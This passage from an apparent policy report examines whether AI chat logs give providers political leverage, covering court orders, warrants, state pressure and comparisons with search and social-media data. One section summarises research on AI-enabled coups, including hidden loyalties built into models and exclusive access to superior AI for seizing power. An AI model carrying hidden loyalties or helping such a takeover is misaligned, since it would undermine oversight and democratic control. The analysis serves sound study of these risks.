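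The reports were not reliable on their own. NPR notes that the operators took credit for events they had not caused, presumably to impress whoever read them. OpenAI had to check their claims against public sources, and it never identified who was behind the Iranian accounts. Even so, exposing the two campaigns served the public, and OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities.

In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and described a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* adds that the activity included planning influence campaigns. Storyboard18's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Chinese and Russian actors* (2025) reports that months earlier, other accounts with suspected links to the Chinese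 government had asked ChatGPT to describe tools for monitoring social media.

When a party uses an AI assistant to plan a campaign, the plan passes through the provider's servers, as do many officials' questions. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. In January 2026 *Politico* reported that the acting head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT.

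Aggregated knowledge of users' reasoning would be of little use for blackmail. To blackmail an official, someone at the provider would have to connect an account to that person, find something damaging in it, and make a threat that couldn't be traced to the company. The first step is easy if the official signed up with a personal email address. Software has made the second easier than it used to be. The third is the hardest, because the victim could tell from the threat where the information came from. Blackmail is also a crime, so a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be taking a large risk to influence one vote on a bill.

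A selective leak is safer for the leaker, who can pass a politician's abandoned draft to a newspaper anonymously. Drafts and prompts are also easy to misrepresent. A minister who asks an assistant for the strongest argument for closing rural hospitals may be preparing for a debate, but the prompt would look terrible on a front page.

Employees of technology companies have misused political and journalistic data before. In December 2022, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, admitted that staff had looked up data on journalists, including their IP addresses, to find out who was leaking to them. The company dismissed four employees. The staff wanted to protect the company from embarrassment. That motive is more ordinary than wanting to seize control of a country, and an AI provider's staff could easily share it.

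There is no public evidence that any AI provider has used chat logs for political leverage, whether through blackmail, a leak or private pressure, though successful blackmail would probably stay secret. Providers also have simpler ways to influence politicians, such as spending on elections. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to spend on American elections.

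AI providers can also gain a subtler kind of power by choosing which influence operations to expose. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American debates about AI, in which OpenAI has a large commercial stake. The accounts may well have been what OpenAI said they were, and voters benefit from knowing about them. But reports like this can also make a company's genuine critics look like foreign agents, and outsiders cannot see whether the company found similar accounts supporting its own position.

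### Courts and the New York Times case

A provider's logs can become a political resource even if the provider does not seek political power, because courts can force it to keep the logs and hand them over.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, arguing that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*).

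OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). So millions of people with no part in the case lost the ability to delete their conversations from OpenAI's servers.

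OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). It also had to keep saving the output of certain accounts.

The publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million logs. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those, but Wang rejected the offer and Stein agreed with Wang. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein considered users' privacy adequately protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the publishers could use the logs. If 3.3% to 3.9% of the 20 million conversations were political,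 as in the two public collections mentioned earlier, the sample would contain 660,000 to 780,000 political conversations.

The case also raised doubts about how much OpenAI could search. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish the company for deleting chat logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to the publishers, an OpenAI engineer's testimony had revealed an internal database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, built before the lawsuit. If the publishers' allegations are correct, OpenAI could learn more from its logs than it had told the court. In early November, the court had not yet ruled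 on the main copyright question, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

The publishers' case established that an American court may put the privacy of many millions of users second to the needs of a private lawsuit. A government that wanted chats preserved for its own reasons could cite it. The publishers themselves wanted evidence about copyright, and nothing suggests that they looked for politicians' secrets.

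### Warrants and privilege

Police can request users' data directly from AI providers. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on what it called the first known American warrant for OpenAI data on a user based on the person's prompts. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse website, who had mentioned two harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, so they asked OpenAI who had written those prompts. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data and disclosed information from 132 accounts, a tiny number for a service of its size.

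Police can use a *reverse warrant* to identify everyone who wrote certain words, rather than to obtain one suspect's chats. American police have used this method with Google searches. In 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court let prosecutors in an arson case use evidence from a warrant for everyone who had searched for the address of the burned house. Few people search for a particular address, but a government could use the same method to identify everyone who had discussed organising a strike at a port. Software that summarises conversations could find them even if they had all used different words. A court might refuse to approve such a broad request, but in countries without independent courts the police may not need a court's approval.

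Political movements, journalists and lawyers often depend on special protection for their communications. The best-known form is *privilege*, which lets a client refuse to disclose confidential conversations with a lawyer. Christakis observes that chatbots feel private but offer nothing like professional secrecy. Altman has argued that the law should create a similar privilege for conversations with AI.

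American judges have ruled differently so far. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had written with Claude about his own defence. His reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to others, including the authorities. The FBI had found the documents by searching Heppner's home, not through Anthropic's logs.

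That same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in an employment case. American law also shields people's preparations for a lawsuit, and the judge treated ChatGPT as a tool for preparing rather than a person to whom she had revealed her thoughts. The two cases differ in several ways; for example, Heppner had lawyers. Until higher courts rule, a campaign that discusses a legal dispute with a consumer assistant should assume that its opponents may read the conversation.

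Journalists face the risk that the state will seek their records from the provider instead of the newsroom. In January 2021, the US Justice Department secretly sought the email records of four *New York Times* reporters from Google, which ran the newspaper's email system. Google resisted, and the department eventually gave up. Email records show whom a reporter wrote to, but a log of AI chats could also show which parts of a story the reporter doubted and how the reporter planned to disguise a source.

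### Reporting users after Tumbler Ridge

Providers sometimes contact the police themselves. In June 2025, however, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after its systems flagged concerning behaviour, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

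The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the Canadian police. The company said the chats had not met its threshold for doing so, which at the time was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It later changed its rules and said it would report such an account under the new ones.

In September, *Mother Jones* published an account of some of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. British Columbia's attorney general said the account shocked her (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026) and asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler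 Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). Several victims and their families have sued the company.

The obvious argument for reporting more users is that an earlier call might have saved eight lives. The argument against it is partly that a classifier could flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning serious violence, and a classifier finds 90% of these 1,200 people but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people, of whom roughly one in 1,100 would be a real threat. Staff can read the flagged chats and dismiss most of them, but some from novelists, worried parents and angry teenagers will still be hard to judge. If people learn that an assistant may report them, some who need help and some who are dangerous will stop confiding in it.

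The main political risk is that the list of things AI providers report grows. A company with a system for finding people who plan a shooting can also use it to find people who plan an illegal protest. This would require no new data, only a different instruction and a government demand.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for details of its policies and of an attacker's interactions with ChatGPT, and in September it ordered the company to produce them. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. A provider can therefore hold the best evidence about its own conduct and contest a public authority's demand for it in court. That ability would also protect users if an authority demanded information it should not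 have.

### Chinese providers and Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China. A foreign official who uses DeepSeek's app should therefore assume that Chinese intelligence could obtain the chats, and that DeepSeek would have little chance of refusing or telling anyone. Several governments have banned the app from official devices.

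It is less clear how often this happens. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance authorities, but published no evidence. Chinese intelligence may also have little interest in most of what foreigners type. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, a ministry can avoid the risk by running one on its own computers, without sending the company any logs.

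American law creates a weaker form of the same problem for everyone else. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must obey valid legal demands for data they control, even if they store it abroad. A French minister who uses ChatGPT therefore depends partly on American courts to keep those conversations private. Unlike in China, companies can challenge demands in independent courts, but a demand can come with an order not to tell the user.

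States can also get data without asking the company. In 2022, an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had paid for information about its critics' accounts. Intelligence services would probably find an AI provider's staff at least as attractive to recruit as Twitter's. A company can reduce this risk by letting fewer people see the logs, or by designing systems that leave staff with no data to hand over.

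### When governments press providers

Governments may come to dominate AI providers, since they can grant contracts, withhold permits and open investigations. Much of the worry about providers assumes instead that providers will dominate governments.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism among recent presidents. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Supporters saw the order as a remedy for bias that the companies had introduced, but it also gives companies that want government business a reason to consider what the government would like their assistants to tell people. In China the pressure is explicit, because rules in force since August 2023 require public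 AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Each government was trying to influence what assistants tell users, and did not need access to users' conversations to do so.

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that can drive away customers well beyond the armed forces. Anthropic challenged this in court. In the surveillance part of the dispute, the government wanted Claude's ability to analyse data about Americans from sources such as commercial records of their movements, rather than the chats of Claude's own users.

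The case shows that a provider can refuse a powerful government but face consequences for it. It also suggests that refusing may achieve little if the government can turn to a competitor. Chat logs are different because no competitor has the same ones. A government that wants to know what the country's nurses are saying about a strike has to go to the companies whose chatbots they use. The longer those companies keep conversations, the more they have to hand over.

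### User data and seizures of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that check would weaken.

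Davidson and colleagues identify three main risk factors. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into models that the government and the army later adopt. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, and they might use it to disable or take control of autonomous weapons.

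User data plays a small part in this argument. All three dangers would remain if every chat log were deleted, because they depend on who controls the most capable models and on what those models have learned to obey. The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose include checking models for hidden loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems more widely.

Users' logs could help someone planning to seize power learn which generals have doubts, which judges are thinking of retiring and which towns are likely to protest. For example, officers who ask an assistant whether they must obey an unlawful order leave a record of their doubts. A list of likely opponents compiled from such logs would contain many errors, but a regime willing to arrest innocent people could still use it.

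Aggregated knowledge of how users reason would be most valuable to a would-be ruler who still depended on people. It could help predict, for example, which soldiers would refuse orders. Those predictions would matter much less once AI systems could replace the soldiers.

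## Comparison with search and social-media data

Search engines and social networks collected records of people's private concerns long before chatbots existed, and critics gave many of the same warnings about them. Enough time has passed to check whether those warnings were accurate.

### The AOL searches

On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 users had made over three months. It released them to help researchers, and had replaced each user's name with a number. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it.

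The *New York Times* identified AOL user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. Before that, Michael Geist recounts in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* (2006), sceptics had said the privacy fears were overblown because nobody had identified a user. According to an extract in *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006), Arnold had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with her surname, and for homes sold in a local housing development. Many people could have made any one of those searches, but AOL's mistake was to keep all of a person's searches under one number, which let a reporter combine the clues.

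The file was also easy to misread. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so anyone who treated her searches as a medical record would have been wrong about her health. *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) quotes two other users' searches, "depression and medical leave" and "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". These are as private as most things people tell a chatbot, but they don't show what the first user was afraid would happen at work or what the second had noticed about the spouse.

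After AOL released users' search logs in 2006, its chief technology officer resigned, and the company later settled a lawsuit brought by users. Critics were right that such records could expose people, but there is no well-known case of anyone using the logs to influence the people in them.

### Biased rankings

A second fear was that a search engine could swing an election by changing the order of its results. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) tested this in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Participants read short descriptions of two or more candidates and said whom they preferred. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone in an experiment could open the same web pages, but the pages were ranked to favour different candidates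 for different groups.

Epstein and Robertson measured the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate, which was 37.1% in their large online experiment with Americans. If 50 people in 100 had supported the candidate beforehand, about 69 would do so afterwards. But these Americans were judging Australia's 2010 election, which most of them knew nothing about. The effect was much smaller, around 10%, among Indians choosing between candidates in their own country's election while it was under way in 2014.

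Epstein, Robertson and colleagues found a shift of 39.0% in a follow-up with 3,600 people, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017). A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning to 13.8%. Alternating between results that favoured each candidate eliminated it. The warnings worked better than the "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment. This may be because someone who distrusts a ranking can scroll down to other people's pages, while the user of a biased assistant has only the assistant's account of the alternatives.

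Critics mostly objected to how Epstein used these results. In 2019 he told a US Senate committee that biased search results had moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He had recorded the search results that 95 people saw, 21 of whom were undecided, and applied the effects from his experiments to the whole electorate. This assumes that ordinary searches, made amid months of news and conversation, affect voters as much as a 15-minute laboratory session does. Google denied ever re-ranking results to manipulate political opinion.

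Robertson and other colleagues later audited the real search engine in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), collecting result pages from the computers of 187 people. Results near the top leaned less to the left than those near the bottom, and Google showed people with different politics largely similar results. This is some evidence against a deliberate tilt toward Democrats, although data from 187 people in early 2017 can't show what voters saw in 2016.

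The experiments show that search rankings can influence people who know little about a choice, but not that Google has used rankings this way. The mock search engine had no record of anyone's past searches, so the experiments measured only the effect of controlling the rankings.

### United States v. Google

Critics also warned that a dominant search engine would use its data to stay dominant, and this warning has the most official support. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The government's case was mainly about contracts that made Google the default on browsers and phones. The contracts brought Google more searches, which helped it improve its results and made it harder for rivals to catch up.

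In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but decided that it had to share some data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lists what approved competitors can get at marginal cost:

- information about the web pages in Google's index, such as their addresses, spam scores and when Google last visited them
- the user data behind two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed, which use records of people's searches to improve the results

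Google must provide the user data at least twice, with privacy protections applied, but it doesn't have to share its algorithms. Fortune (2025) reports that the order doesn't cover advertising data. Competitors may use the data in AI products as well as search engines. They can also show Google's results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that.

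Some critics think this is far too little. Sandeep Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the courts let Google keep its competitive weapons. Technology-policy researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute argue that Mehta cut the data-sharing proposals so much that they may not work.

Putting the order into practice has been slow. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) estimated that competitors would receive data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports that Mehta refused that month to suspend the order during Google's appeal, because nobody yet knew who would get the data or under what safeguards.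 Google can ask again, and MLex (2026) reports that the government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access.

Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government's proposals went beyond the order. The government has also appealed, to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. So more than two years after the monopoly ruling, the remedy for Google's data advantage could still change or disappear.

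### Europe's version, and why chats are harder to share

Google's first attempt to comply with the European Union's own data-sharing rule shows how privacy can conflict with competition. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches, and hardly any competitors wanted the remaining data.

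In July 2026 the European Commission ordered a different method, which it describes in *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must separate each user's searches from one another, remove those that are very long or contain rare terms such as full names, and ensure that every user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others. Recipients must pass audits and may not try to identify anyone, combine the data with other records or use it to train general-purpose AI models. Providers of AI chatbots that offer search can apply. Google has until January 2027 to finalise its prices.

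Separating the searches avoids AOL's mistake. A search like "hospital notice period" is still useful to a competitor that doesn't know what else the person looked for. Chats would lose much more of their value if treated this way. The nurse's first message, with her night shifts, her husband's contract and her promise, would probably be too long and unusual to pass the filters. "Make it softer" would pass, but it is meaningless without the letter. A regulator that wanted to share OpenAI's chat logs with its competitors would have to choose between removing most of the reasoning and exposing the people who wrote it.

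### What Facebook Likes reveal

People feared that trivial clicks on social media would reveal their characters, and that companies would then exploit them. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel's 2013 paper *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* provided much of the evidence that such clicks reveal character. It used the Facebook Likes, profiles and test results of 58,466 American volunteers. The researchers used software to condense each person's Likes into 100 numbers and look for statistical links between those numbers and the person's traits.

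Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It scored 88% for gay and straight men and 95% for Black and white Americans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Liked explicitly gay pages, so the model mostly relied on less obvious clues. It was weaker on personality traits, the best predicted of which was openness to experience, where its predictions correlated with people's test scores at 0.43.

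These percentages come from comparing pairs, so they don't mean that 85% or 88% of the labels on a list would be correct. When the group is rare, most of the labels can be wrong, as in the example of undecided voters. Still, the study established that Facebook could infer sensitive facts that people had not stated.

There is less evidence that such inferences make advertising much more powerful. For *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that reached about 3.5 million people. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than those that didn't. But in the experiment with a beauty retailer, only about 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people who saw the advertisements bought anything, or about one in 8,000. Dean Eckles and colleagues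 (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, determined who in each audience saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their purchases.

### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a reminder to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. Facebook assigned users to the three groups at random. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) describe the results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

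The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million of these people. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw nothing, with a margin of error of about 0.33 points. The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of the people who saw the message. This estimate is less certain than the 0.39-point difference because the effect on friends is harder to measure.

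*Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2014), described how Facebook could abuse reminders to vote by showing them only to people likely to support its preferred candidate. If 20 million users were evenly divided between two parties and a reminder raised turnout by 0.39 points, showing it only to one party's supporters would give that party about 39,000 extra votes.

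| Who sees the reminder | Extra votes for party A | Extra votes for party B | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million users | 39,000 | 39,000 | 0 |
| Only A's 10 million supporters | 39,000 | 0 | 39,000 |
| 10 million users labelled as A's supporters, 85% correctly | 33,150 | 5,850 | 27,300 |

The change in the margin here comes entirely from knowing who supports which party. A provider that knows nothing about its users can still help one candidate through slanted answers from its assistant, but not through a neutral reminder to vote. Turnout is therefore a better example of a knowledge advantage than persuasion. The knowledge doesn't have to be intimate, though, since many American states record voters' party registration and campaigns already use those records. There is no public evidence that Facebook ever showed its reminder to only one side.

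In January 2012 Facebook tested whether the posts people saw affected their mood. For a week, it hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report the results for 689,003 users in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Hiding negative posts reduced the share of negative words by 0.07 points.

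The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, so small that Facebook could detect them only because it had so many users. Software measured these effects by counting words, but a person can write cheerfully while feeling miserable. The experiment caused an outcry mainly because users did not know they were taking part. The journal that published it added a statement of concern about consent, and Facebook introduced new rules for reviewing its research.

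### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan collected data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica through a Facebook personality quiz app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The app gathered details such as Likes, birthdays and home towns. Kogan's company used these to predict the personalities of about 30 million Americans and matched the scores to voter records.

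There is much less evidence about what Cambridge Analytica achieved. The firm worked for the campaign of Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination in 2016, and then for Donald Trump's. It claimed it could tailor political messages to personality, but in 2017 its executives conceded to the *New York Times* that it had not used personality profiles for Trump. Kogan later said the scores were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get them all right, though by then he had good reason to play down their value.

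Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized and examined the company's data, reported in 2020 that most of its methods were standard and used widely available technology. She also found that some of its staff worried it was exaggerating what it could do, and that the company had not worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries.

There is stronger evidence that the 2016 Trump campaign tried to discourage people from voting. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a database that the campaign had used and that Cambridge Analytica staff had contributed to. It put 3.5 million Black Americans in a group labelled "Deterrence", apparently because the campaign hoped they would stay at home. Nobody has shown how many people the campaign discouraged, and it did not need personality scores to try.

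After the scandal, Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its privacy practices. Facebook had stopped most apps from collecting friends' data before the scandal, and it restricted outside access further afterward. These restrictions protected users but also made it harder for honest researchers to study the company.

### The three kinds of data side by side

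The table compares typical search, social-media and chat products.

| | Search | Social media | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user reveals | Topics and immediate needs, usually in a few words | Contacts, tastes and posts written for other people | Circumstances, options and drafts, often in full sentences |
| Candor | Usually high, though people also search for others | Lower in public posts, higher in what people watch | Often high, though some users hold back |
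| Whether the reasons for a choice are visible | Rarely | Sometimes, in posts and comments | Often, though they may be excuses |
| Cost of analyzing free text | Low, as searches are short | Low for text, higher for video | Low: about $490 per million conversations in 2024 |
| Whether the company also writes the reply | Increasingly, in AI summaries above other people's pages | Mostly not; it chooses which posts people see | Yes |
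| Whether the company sees outcomes | Clicks and many purchases | Clicks, many purchases, and news such as a new job | Mostly what users report, plus ratings and some sales from ads |
| Number of competitors | Few; Google has over 90% of the European market | Several large networks | Several; ChatGPT had 64.5% of website visits and Gemini 21.5% in January 2026 |
| What outsiders can audit | Rankings, through test searches, and Google's public search trends | Public posts and advertising archives, but few private feeds | Answers to test prompts, donated chats and the provider's own statistics |

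People are not clearly more candid with chatbots than with search engines, into which they have long typed things they would hide from a pollster. *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2014) compared how often people in different parts of the United States searched for a racist slur with how they voted. It estimated that prejudice had lost Barack Obama about four percentage points of the national vote, an effect that surveys had mostly missed. The search data came from Google's public search trends, whereas no AI provider lets outsiders look up how often its users in each region express a particular doubt.

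Language models have made it cheap to summarise posts, comments and emails as well as chats, so companies that hold old social-media archives can now learn more from them.

Markets are harder to compare because shares of website visits are a poor measure of how easily users can switch. Social media has several large networks, but a person's friends may use only one. The Federal Trade Commission failed to prove in court that Meta has a monopoly and has appealed, and business groups have urged the appeals court to reject the appeal, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. Users can leave ChatGPT without persuading their friends to move, although they lose their saved history.

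### Is chat data a new kind of power?

There is little evidence so far that chats give a provider more power than search and social-media data do. People who think they do can point to a difference in information, since chats differ in what users reveal and in how visible their reasons are. The nurse's searches and Likes, for example, would rarely show the promise that keeps her in her job. But when the same people's ChatGPT and search histories were compared, chats were better for inferring some traits and worse for others. Giving a model people's own explanations of their views made it less than one point more persuasive.

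The strongest evidence of a new power concerns the provider's control over the reply. In the shopping experiment, an assistant instructed to persuade people steered far more of them to sponsored books than a search page did. It needed no archive of past chats to do this, so the result is evidence for the power of chat products rather than of chat data. Chat and search are also becoming more alike as search engines write more of their own answers.

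The rows on candor, the cost of analysis, outcomes and competitors support the opposite claim, that this is another exaggerated alarm. People were already candid in their searches, text analysis is now cheap for everyone, and Google and Meta see more of what people eventually do. Chat is less dominated by one company than search is. The history of personality profiling also supports this claim, since Cambridge Analytica had data on tens of millions of people and achieved little with it.

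Later research on social media also found smaller effects than many people expected. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of Meta's ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). After three months, the chronological feed had greatly changed what people saw but had not detectably changed how polarised they were. Other researchers later noted that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual ranking during the study, which may have made the comparison less representative.

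However, the earlier critics were right about some things. AOL exposed its users, and a court found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally. The predictions that did badly were mostly about controlling people's minds through detailed profiles. That record is a good reason to doubt similar claims about chat histories, but a weaker reason to dismiss worries about leaks or market power. It is also limited evidence about assistants that can argue with users, because Cambridge Analytica had to place short advertisements on someone else's website and could not answer when a voter objected.

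The row on audits supports neither claim. If outsiders can't see the replies individual users get, they will struggle to distinguish a false alarm from real abuse. Researchers could record what Google showed 187 people because a ranking is a list of links that software can compare. Two assistants' answers to the same question may differ in hundreds of harmless ways, which makes a harmful difference much harder to spot.

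### When one company has all three

Google has a search engine, YouTube and Gemini. Meta has Facebook, Instagram and Meta AI, and although it does not run a general web search engine, people search within its apps. Both companies can therefore hold search, social-media and chatbot records of the same person. Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements, and in January 2026 Google introduced an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history.

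Other records probably add most to chats by showing what users went on to do. OpenAI may know why the nurse hesitates but never learn whether she resigned. If she uses Meta AI and later lists the clinic as her employer on Facebook, Meta has both her reasoning and the outcome. Suppose 10,000 nurses tell Meta AI that they want to leave, and 1,500 later list a new employer. Meta could compare the worries of those who left with the worries of those who stayed, then use this aggregate knowledge to predict whether another nurse will leave. The Facebook records would give Meta the outside check that Google Flu Trends needed.

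Nobody appears to have published a test of how much this improves predictions. The sample would be biased toward people who update their profiles, and some would have changed jobs for reasons they never mentioned. Combining records also helps less when they contain the same information, and a nurse who tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job will often search about leaving too. The company learns more from a Facebook post about her new job than from another search about notice periods.

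Companies without all three kinds of data are trying to get what they lack. Facebook once used Onavo to see what people did in other companies' apps, and OpenAI now offers browser memories and lets advertisers report sales. The American remedies could also give AI companies some of Google's search data. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) includes the parties' list of Google's competitors, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The list concerns where committee staff may work afterwards, so being on it does not mean that a company has qualified for data. Google must protect users' identities before it shares anything, so the data should help an assistant find better web pages but not show OpenAI what the nurse searched for.

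Google and Meta can probably get more out of each chat than a company that has only chats, but they depend on chats less. If Meta lost every conversation with its assistant, it would still have data on people's friends, their viewing habits and the purchases that advertisers report. The same loss would leave OpenAI without most of what it knows about its users.

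## Promises, contracts and laws that limit providers

Company policies, contracts with business customers, and laws that mostly predate chatbots govern what OpenAI or Meta does with its chat logs. A safeguard may limit profiling of individuals, aggregate knowledge about users, or steering of users, but few limit all three. Safeguards also differ in who can check that the provider complies and who can change the rule.

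### How long company promises last

Anthropic used to stand out because it did not train on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*, but it ended that policy on 28 August 2025. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had 41 days to decide whether to allow training, and after that they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. The change covered only new or resumed chats and did not apply to business accounts or API customers. Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still train on chats flagged for safety review or sent in as feedback, according to ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out*, a summary of the January 2026 policy.

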